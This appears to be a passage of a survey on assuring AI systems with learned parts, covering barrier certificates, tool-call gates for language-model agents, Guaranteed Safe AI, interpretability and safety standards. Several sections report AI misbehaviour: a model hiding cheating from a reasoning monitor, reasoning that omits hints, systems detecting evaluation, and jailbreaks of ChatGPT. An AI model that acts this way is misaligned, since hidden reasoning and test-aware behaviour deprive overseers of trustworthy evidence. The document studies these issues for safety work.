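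Few systems have a certificate as simple as the car's, so researchers train neural networks to supply one, and these networks are hard to verify. The car's calculation used a rate of change, but *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out that a ReLU network has kinks where no such rate exists. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods also assume that engineers know exactly how the system moves, and rely on solvers whose work grows exponentially with the network's size.

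Researchers usually train a candidate certificate, try to verify it and train it again if the proof fails. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) combine training and verification in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. During training, they measure violations over whole sets of states instead of single points, so a training error of zero proves that the certificate is valid. They report that the method scales well with the number of state variables. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead proposes checking the certificate while the system runs, which could avoid work on states that the system never approaches.

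A certificate can also become out of date. If a warehouse installs a new shelf, the old certificate doesn't mark the shelf's space as unsafe. Someone has to tell the system about the change. The method in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) then keeps the old certificate function wherever the change has no effect, uses a new one in the affected region and proves that the combination is a valid certificate.

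### From the model to the road

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate a guarantee about a model from a guarantee about the real system. They connect the two with the rule

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model, x is the data or other material behind it, w is the real system and e is its environment. Together they make up u. If the model satisfies the guarantee Ĝ and the assumption A holds, the real system satisfies the corresponding guarantee G. For the car, Ĝ is true on every road because it concerns only the model. A is the assumption that the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second, which is false on the wet road.

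The three researchers collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime guards. When they sorted the assumptions by subject, 53.8% of the labels concerned the model and only 8.5% sensing and perception. They suspect that many papers rely on accurate sensors without saying so. Guards depend on sensors, so even a perfect shield can't protect a tank whose level gauge is stuck at 50 litres.

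The tank's shield guarantees safety only while its model is correct. If water flows in at 3 litres a second, which the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield no longer has to meet any requirement. Engineers can use such a mismatch as an alarm if they can observe it, but Zheng and colleagues note that some properties depend on physical conditions that a monitor can't observe. For example, a car's monitor may not be able to measure how slippery a road is until the car brakes.

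### Checking a language model's tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, send a message or change a file. A gate between the model and its tools can check each request before it takes effect, including the tool requested, its inputs, whether the user has given permission and what the agent did earlier. For example, a rule might allow the agent to delete a database only after a backup has finished. A short program can enforce this rule by checking the record of earlier calls, regardless of how the model produced the request.

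The program can't determine whether the user wanted to delete that database. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure, and separates the approval procedure from the judgement about what a change means. The gate strictly enforces the procedure, but the judgement remains probabilistic and depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A conventional shield instead enforces a formal rule about the system's state.

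Mistaken refusals add up over long tasks. If a gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, independently of each other, an agent that makes 40 calls per task will meet at least one mistaken refusal in about a third of its tasks. Developers can relax the gate to avoid this, but it may then approve more harmful calls. A guard also covers only the channels it controls.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious guard, which would cover anything an advanced AI might do. Each AI system would have a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would produce a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others could check. Developers could then let an untrusted AI propose actions but allow only those the verifier certifies.

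The proposal allows for uncertainty about the world. Suppose the world model gives a 1% probability that the road is wet and allows no other conditions. The verifier could certify that a car whose guard brakes at 50 metres has at most a 1% chance of hitting the obstacle. If the guard brakes at 90 metres, the limit would be 0. Under the proposal, the world model should also include every relevant effect and, where feasible, overestimate the range of outcomes. It would then have to include ice, and if the brakes slow the car on ice by only 1 metre per second every second, the guard would have to brake at 210 metres.

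Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got past its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

The world model is the hardest part to trust. Engineers can measure brakes, but nobody has a reliable model of how millions of people will react to an AI's advice, and a capable planner may find plans that work only because the model is wrong. Supporters can reply that testing also depends on assumptions. A million safe test miles prove little if human drivers start driving more aggressively around driverless cars. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down so that people can examine them, but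 an effect nobody thought of will be missing from both the world model and the tests.

The specification raises a similar problem. The paper acknowledges that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggests writing definitions for particular settings or using several specifications at once. This approach is realistic for a rule such as keeping aircraft 500 feet apart, but a general assistant that had to avoid harm under every plausible definition might be able to do very little. The paper also suggests learning specifications, but a learned specification is another learned part whose errors somebody has to rule out.

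Scale is also a problem. The proof about aircraft advice took ten days, though the state was described by only four numbers and the previous advice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that AI models could propose the proofs, so that the verifier only has to check them. This would help if capable models can write such proofs, but only when a usable proof exists and is short enough to check.

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's original aim was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. One branch was to develop the machine learning for a general workflow. ARIA (2025) stopped selecting teams for that branch's second phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that he expected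 new frontier models to have many of the necessary capabilities anyway, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable.

The programme has since cancelled that branch and expanded its work on mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme will apply the tools to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical advisor. Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Software is a sensible place to start, because a program's text determines much of what it does, and engineers can model it far more exactly than a road or a society. Success there would show that AI can help produce proofs on a useful scale, but not that anyone can write an adequate world model for an AI that acts among people.

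## How much must people understand of a learned part's inner workings?

A guard can work even if nobody knows how the learned part reaches its decisions, but it enforces only the rules that engineers thought to write. To find dangers that no rule covers, people may have to look inside the learned part. A network named "perceiver" or "world model" won't necessarily learn to do what its name suggests, though dividing a system into named parts seems like a good start.

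### A world model in name only

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns Go, chess and shogi without having their rules programmed into its search. It has three networks. The representation network h turns an observation of the board into a state, which is a list of numbers. The dynamics network g takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The prediction network f takes a state and returns a value and a probability for each move. The program looks ahead by applying g repeatedly, so g serves as its world model.

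Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI tools for reasoning, points out that g need not represent the game in a way that people could interpret. Developers train the three networks together to choose good moves and to be consistent with each other. Suppose T is any reversible way of scrambling a state's numbers, and replace the networks with

h′(o) = T(h(o)), g′(s, a) = T(g(T⁻¹(s), a)), f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s)).

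The new networks give the same values and move probabilities as the old ones for every sequence of moves, because each T⁻¹ undoes the T before it. Training that depends only on these outputs doesn't favor a readable state over a scrambled one. The state can also omit anything that doesn't affect the outputs. If a delivery robot learned in this way and its reward never depended on the people it passed, its world model might not represent them.

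Ought recommends training each part on its own job instead. In a system that answers questions, one network could learn to write search queries, another to pick relevant passages and a third to summarise them, each from human examples or feedback on that step. But developers can usually improve the final answers by training all three together afterwards, which can change what each part does. Ought expects strong pressure to train the parts together, and acknowledges that in vision and language, systems trained as a whole have performed much better than structured ones.

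### Reading the network

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They trained probes, simple formulas that predict a concept, such as king safety, from the numbers inside the network. The probes predicted many of these concepts accurately, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the numbers inside the network and see whether its output changes. Erik Jenner and colleagues did this in 2024 with the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The policy network chooses a move without explicit search. On selected puzzles, its choice depended unusually strongly on what it had stored about the squares of later moves. When Leela found a single best line of play, a probe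 could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This matters for Yudkowsky's claim that AlphaGo's alignment comes from its written search. If a policy network also looks ahead, engineers who read only the written code will miss some of the search. But the experiment covered only a few moves in chosen positions. Engineers who read a network can also miss its worst faults. Researchers exposed KataGo's weakness with rings by training an opponent against it.

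In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of research on networks' internal mechanisms have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. The Leela result is a counterexample to the strongest form of that claim, that the research has provided no insight at all, but it explains only one ability of one network.

### Replacing the network

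Engineers can also use a network to train a readable program and then run the program instead. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, which produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. VIPER runs the system with the tree in control, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on these examples. This is better than copying only the network's own runs, because a tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visits.

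VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake can do more harm. If the best and worst actions are worth 10 and 9.9 in one state, and 10 and −50 in another, the second state gets 600 times as much weight. The trees performed as well as the networks on a version of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole. The team also proved that a tree for a simpler form of Pong never loses.

In these tasks, a few meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position, describe each state. A tree that worked from camera images would have to test individual pixels, and with 20 levels of tests it could have about a million paths. Readable programs can also perform worse than networks. In a driving simulator, programs that Abhinav Verma and colleagues derived from a network in 2018 lapped more slowly than the network, but drove more smoothly and coped better with new tracks.

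Nobody has to understand the network if the tree runs the system. But if engineers keep the network and use the tree only to explain it, any disagreement between the tree and the network matters, because a tree that matches the network in 99% of states may be wrong about exactly the states in which the network is dangerous.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tested explanations of how a network works by using them to prove how accurate it is. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short sequence. Running a transformer on every possible input would prove its exact accuracy, but for sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, about 16.8 million.

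Suppose the explanation is that the network gives the most weight to the largest number and then copies it. A program can check how reliably the network copies each of the 64 numbers and how much weight it gives each number relative to every other, which takes about 64² = 4,096 comparisons. It can then calculate a lower limit on the network's accuracy without running the network on every sequence. If the explanation is wrong, the limit will be low.

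The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs appeared to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave higher limits. The main obstacle was the many small errors that no explanation covered. A proof must allow for them all adding up in the same direction, even if they would normally mostly cancel.

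### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC aims for accurate estimates instead of proofs, so it can assume that unexplained errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If analyzing the network shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples in total, while measuring the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

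ARC's central conjecture is the Matching Sampling Principle. It states that every type of network M has an estimator G that is at least as good as sampling if it receives a suitable explanation π. The explanation may be no longer than roughly the list of the network's weights θ. With about as much computing as 1/ε² runs of the network, G must satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

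Here x and c are random parts of the input. For each c, the estimator must predict the network's average output over all x. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. Without c, the explanation could simply contain the answer. G must also be mechanistic, like ARC's explanations, although ARC has no formal definition of this requirement.

For instance, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs, while a rough analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

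In ARC's approach, the explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. People may therefore need to understand only the estimator.

Suppose a unit's input z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas sampling would need about 340,000 runs to estimate it with a typical error of 0.001. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of calculation to networks with several layers. They describe the distribution of each layer's outputs with averages, correlations and more complex statistics, which they calculate from those of the layer before. So far the method works for networks with random weights.

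ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers of n units each, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε, while the paper's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof requires ε to be small enough and the units to use polynomials instead of ReLUs. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling, though they often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimised the code. They did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as N samples require, their estimates were sometimes within 30% for events 100 times rarer than one in N.

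Deeper networks are harder to estimate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width and K measures how complex the statistics are. ARC is offering prizes of at least $100,000 in a contest to improve its methods. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 32 layers deep and 256 units wide. With K = 3, their conjectured limit is 8³ = 512 times as high as for the four-layer networks. The second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses 16 layers of 1,024 units, the same ratio of depth to width as in the four-layer networks.

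### Networks with a few hundred weights

Trained networks are much harder to explain than random ones, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The researchers also used what they learned to build better networks by hand:

| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy of trained network | How well ARC understands it | Accuracy of handmade network |
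|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly | 99% |

ARC measures understanding by counting surprises in bits. Checking whether one weight is positive or negative counts as one bit, because either result was possible. For the smallest network, the checks added up to about 40 bits and explained its accuracy almost exactly. ARC counts this as full understanding because training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to find weights that work so well. Counting bits prevents a long list of separate cases from passing as an explanation.

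For the network with 432 weights, ARC identified what several units compute but could not use this to produce an estimate that competes with sampling. In his August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026), ARC's vice president of research, still called producing such an estimate surprisingly difficult. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many weights as this network.

ARC hopes to build up the explanation during training, as each step adds structure to the weights. It doubts that anyone could reliably build it after training, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC also needs a way to describe real inputs, because analyzing a network can't reveal how often users ask about homework, for example. Someone still has to define mathematically which outputs are bad.

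In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimates a 10% chance that the organisation will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks every network's behaviour very likely has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding it is about as easy as training the network. The evidence from AlgZoo suggests that designers of composed systems can't yet rely on these methods for any trained part of useful size.

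### Cars and elephants

Trained networks are hard to explain, which is a reason to build systems from parts that people already understand. In *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) compares two ways to get a safe vehicle. People can repair a broken car, or they can study a healthy elephant until they can make it behave predictably. The car stands for systems built from modules, probabilistic programs and formal methods, and the elephant for a large trained network. If simple principles explain intelligent behaviour, he asks, why would it be easier to extract them from a network than to build them in? His follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, describes this as a choice between engineering and reverse engineering.

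Wentworth replied that people don't yet know the principles needed to build an AI system the way engineers build a car, and that they study trained networks to learn them. He added that symbols in a composed system reliably mean what people intended only if engineers attach them to the right structures inside the network. Training a network to output the right symbols isn't enough, as reasoning shortcuts show. Dividing the system into modules doesn't help much if nobody knows what the signals between them mean.

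Krueger agreed that the symbols need the right meaning but denied that people must understand the network's inner workings to achieve this. They might instead learn how to train networks so that symbols get the intended meanings, or test the results. Research on shortcuts gives him some support, because remedies such as prototypes work well on simple tasks without anyone analysing the network's inner workings, though they don't yet work well on street scenes.

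Holtman sided with Krueger. He wrote that software engineers who prove programs safe gave up long ago on proving things about tangled code that merely passes its tests, and instead write programs so that a proof is possible. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, objected that people can benefit from partial understanding. He argued that they can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger doubted that such evidence would be strong without a much fuller understanding.

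ARC's later results support both sides. Its researchers couldn't fully explain the network trained on the task with ten numbers, but they built a better one by hand, which fits Krueger's view that engineering can be easier. However, they got the idea for it by studying the trained network, as Wentworth would expect. Programmers can also find the second-largest number with a few lines of code, whereas nobody knows how to write a program by hand that does most of what a large language model can do.

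### Retargeting the search

Wentworth has proposed a way to combine the two approaches, called retargeting the search. Wentworth assumes that a capable network contains a general search process that can pursue many goals, and an internal concept close to the goal people want the search to pursue, such as the user's intent. Researchers would find both and set the search's goal to that concept. They could also connect the concept to a hand-written search, which would give a composed system with readable logic and learned symbols.

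Critics doubted that networks contain a search people could redirect so easily. Efficient search depends on shortcuts, many of which serve only one goal. A chess program's methods for judging who will win are little help in keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answered that programs can generate shortcuts for new goals by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful lower bound on the length of a route between any two points.

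Leela's look-ahead serves only one goal, so it doesn't settle the matter. Another critic thought a network might consider just ten plans and choose the best. It would then make most of the important decisions while generating the plans, and changing the goal afterwards might have little effect.

A redirected search could also exploit errors in the learned concept. For example, the system's concept of "what the user intends" might include cases where the user has been misled into approving. Wentworth himself doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence.

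### Reasoning written in words

People can read a language model's written reasoning without special tools, but the text is a good explanation of the model's answer only if the answer depends on that text. Suppose a model writes that 12 passengers with 3 bags each have 36 bags. Engineers can test this by changing the 36 to 40 and letting the model continue. If it still gives an answer based on 36, the answer didn't depend on the written number.

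Written reasoning can also leave out what most influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Written reasoning is more informative when a task has too many steps for the model to solve without writing some down. A plan to break into a computer system may require many such steps, while a biased answer to a single question may require none.

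Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a second model could catch cheating on programming tasks by reading the first model's reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the first model learned to cheat without writing about it. A model might also adapt its reasoning to its readers in other ways. According to *Returning to ARC*, current systems already detect when people are evaluating them.

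In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reading a model's reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Developers who use written reasoning to justify trusting a planner therefore have to test again, for each new model, whether the reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Even when it does, it provides evidence only about the runs whose reasoning a person or program has read.

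## How predictable must a learned part be, and what do engineering standards ask?

Nobody can yet fully explain a trained network of useful size, so engineers usually rely on evidence of how often it fails. The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure can cause and on what else could prevent that harm.

### Harm and what stands in its way

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out this approach in *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469. The report defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Engineers reduce a risk until it is tolerable. They should first try to design the danger out, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings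 to users.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car once every 100 hours, and the engineers will tolerate one collision in 100 million hours. The car may then fail to stop for only one pedestrian in a million, so its perceiver may miss no more than that if nothing else can stop the car. If a separate radar brake stops the car in 999 of every 1,000 cases the perceiver misses, the perceiver may miss one pedestrian in 1,000. For a slow delivery robot that would only bruise people, the engineers might tolerate one collision every 10,000 hours. If pedestrians step in front of it as often as they do the car, its perceiver could miss one in 100 without a second brake.

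Aviation has some of the strictest targets. Regulators require a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. They apply such rates to hardware, which wears out at random, but for software they specify how carefully it must be developed. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives for programs whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for those whose failure would have only minor effects.

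### Three billion hours

One reason for treating software differently is that tests can't show such low failure rates. If a part fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

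The engineers would need 3,000 encounters without a miss if the perceiver has a radar brake as a backup, and three million if it doesn't. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

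A large fleet can drive enough miles to test less demanding targets. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by 2026, though it updated its software along the way.

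Updates matter because the calculation assumes that every trial tests the same part. If developers retrain a network every month, they can collect at most 7.3 million hours on each version from 10,000 copies. Even with no failures, that shows only that the version fails less than once in about 2.4 million hours. Developers can argue that a new version resembles the old one, but they need evidence for that. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, so trials in sunshine can't show how often the part fails in snow.

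### Parts that fail together

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed if the parts fail independently. Suppose a system fails only if two such parts fail in the same hour. Each part could then fail once in about 32,000 hours, and the system would still meet the target of one failure in a billion hours. Engineers could support that failure rate for each part with 95,000 hours of testing, which 100 copies could complete in 40 days.

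But this depends on the two parts failing independently, and tests of that length can't show that they do. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in 1993. Both parts could pass all their tests and still share a fault that makes them fail together once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows.

Programs written independently can still share faults. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone.

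Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a formula for this effect in 1985. If θ is the probability of failure on a given input, two parts that are equally good at every kind of input fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what engineers would expect from independent parts. The second grows with the difference between easy and hard inputs. Suppose two camera networks each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog, and 5% of encounters happen in fog. Each misses about 0.6% overall. Both miss the same pedestrian in about one encounter in 2,000, whereas independent networks would do so in about one in 28,000. If the engineers replace the second camera with a radar that misses 0.6% in any weather, the rate falls to one in 28,000, although the radar is no better on average than the camera.

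Learned parts may also fail together because their developers trained them on the same images, copied the labels from the same source or started from the same pretrained model, as Waymo did with its driver and Critic. If 5% of each part's failures have a shared cause, two parts that each fail once in 1,000 trials will fail together about once in 20,000 trials, rather than once in a million as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third part with the same shared cause barely lowers that rate. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one set of questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

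ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in cars' electronics, lets engineers split a strict requirement into weaker requirements on two parts, but only if they can show the parts are sufficiently independent. For two networks, showing this means examining where their data and weights came from and testing them together on the hardest inputs.

### Usage levels and technology classes

Ordinary software standards don't transfer easily to neural networks. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must connect each function of aviation software to a written requirement and test that requirement, which nobody can do for a single weight in a network. Standards for critical software also require tests that exercise the code thoroughly, but a program that runs a network does nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input.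 A test with one photograph may therefore exercise almost all of the code and still provide hardly any evidence about how the network will handle the next photograph.

TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), offers a way to sort learned parts instead. It assigns each one a usage level, which depends on its connection to the safety function. A safety function is whatever keeps the equipment safe in a particular dangerous event, such as the emergency brakes of a car:

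| Usage level | Where engineers use the learned part | Example for a car with emergency brakes |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | A network decides when to brake |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making automatic decisions | A network reports that a brake sensor is wearing out |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model helps to write the braking program |
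| B2 | Only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A language model helps to write the program that reports worn sensors |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learned driver affects how often the brakes must intervene |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A voice assistant chooses music |

Level C shows a limit of guarding a learned controller. Suppose the emergency brakes fail once in 10,000 uses. If the learned driver needs them every 1,000 hours, the car will have an accident about every 10 million hours. If a retrained driver needs them every 10 hours, the car will have an accident about every 100,000 hours. The risk is then 100 times as high, even though everything the engineers proved about the brakes is still true.

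The technology class depends on how well existing methods can handle the part. Engineers can develop and review a Class I part under existing safety standards. A Class II part needs additional methods, such as extra verification. No known methods are enough for a Class III part. Pieces of one system can belong to different classes. For example, the library that multiplies a network's matrices may be in Class I while the trained network is in Class II or III.

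At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no suitable set of methods for a Class III part. At level D, engineers can use a part of any class if they can show it is properly separated. A learned driver that nobody can analyse is therefore a problem under this scheme, even with a guard behind it, unless the engineers can show that it doesn't affect the guard's function.

Engineers can also try to move a part into a better class. Under TR 5469, they may be able to treat a model as Class I if they analyse and verify its learned parameters after training. A small decision tree, like those Bastani and colleagues extracted from networks, would be a natural candidate. According to the report, most neural networks have parameters too complex for this.

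TR 5469 provides information and an example classification but sets no binding requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, explains that existing general safety standards don't address AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. Engineers would apply the requirements in Part 1 together with existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the page for Part 1 from DIN, the German standards body. The comment period on a draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

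### Arguments for cars

PAS 8800 (ISO, December 2024) is a specification for AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 but also covers cases where the network's output is not good enough even though nothing is broken. The developer has to justify the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Engineers call such a justification an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American organisation UL, centres the evaluation on this argument. It lists topics the developer has to address, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. Two companies could therefore satisfy it with very different evidence, and the evaluation depends heavily on how critically the assessors read the argument.

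AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, shows how to build the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages. For the perceiver with a radar brake behind it, they might go as follows:

1. The engineers define the perceiver's job and derive its target, one missed pedestrian in 1,000, from the safety requirements for the whole car.
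2. They turn the target into requirements they can test, such as detecting anyone between 5 and 60 metres away, including people who are partly hidden.
3. They show that the data cover those requirements, with enough children, wheelchair users and night scenes.
4. They justify their choice of network and training method.
5. They test the network on data that its developers did not use, and may verify some properties formally.
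6. They install it in the car, test it there and check that the assumptions from the earlier stages hold.

The first-stage target depends on the radar brake, so an engineer who moves the network to a car without one has to start again. Good work in later stages also doesn't correct an early mistake. The designers of Uber's test vehicle made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, and a perceiver that met all its second-stage requirements could still have had that fault.

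### Rules for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, and bases its requirements on both that level and the system's effect on safety, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work together with them, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. A network that suggests a route to a pilot would thus need less evidence than one that flies the route alone, if both could cause the same harm.

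EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI later. EASA (2026) has also released a draft of its last planned concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August and extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3.

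The industry is writing its own standard in parallel, which SAE in the US will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE in Europe as ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

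| Document | Field | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | General | Published in January 2024, without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | General | In preparation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | First edition published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Third edition published in 2023 |
| AMLAS | Any learned component | Published in 2021 as guidance |
| EASA specifications | Aviation | Proposed, with a second proposal to link them to existing rules |
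| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | Aviation | Draft |

Aircraft manufacturers are still waiting for final rules. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation, while companies were already demonstrating cockpit AI.

### Explanations, updates and operating limits

These documents call for much less understanding than interpretability researchers hope for. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for information about a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail suited to the safety and operational context. A pilot might need to know within a second that a network's estimate has low confidence, while an accident investigator might need a record of every input. Neither needs to know what each unit computes. EASA adds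 that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has training and a workable way to override the system and recover.

Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, a part at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, because continuous learning gradually moves its behaviour away from what engineers tested. A part at level D may keep learning after deployment, since it can't affect the safety function.

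UL 4600 relies more on monitoring. The developer chooses measurements that would reveal a false claim in the assurance case and tracks them while the product is in use. Suppose the developer claims that the perceiver misses one pedestrian in 1,000, but the records show that it misses one in 200. The claim is false even if the radar brake prevented every collision, and the engineers can act on the discrepancy before someone is hurt.

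Every claim about failure rates also needs operating limits. Developers of driverless cars call these limits the operational design domain, which might be dry roads in one city at up to 15 metres per second. A narrower domain makes the evidence easier to collect, but the car has to detect when it leaves the domain. If a network detects wet roads, it also needs a target and an assurance case. The problem is harder for EASA's Level 3, where the human user may be absent during operation.

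### What the part is optimising for

These documents cover whether a learned part performs its function reliably enough. None appears to require evidence that the part is benign in Christiano's sense. In functional safety, failures come either from random hardware faults or from systematic faults in design or development. An engineer could count a bad training objective as a systematic fault, but would discover it only through the behaviour it causes. The definition of harm also excludes many things alignment researchers worry about, such as a model that misleads its users without injuring anyone or damaging anything.

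This omission hardly matters for a network that measures distances, but it undermines the statistics for a planner that can detect tests. Three million test runs without a failure show a failure rate below one in a million only if the planner behaves the same way in use as in the tests. If it doesn't, no number of runs can establish that rate, and adding an independent second planner that also behaves differently in tests doesn't help. The assurance case would then need other evidence, either about the planner's aims or about limits on what it can affect.

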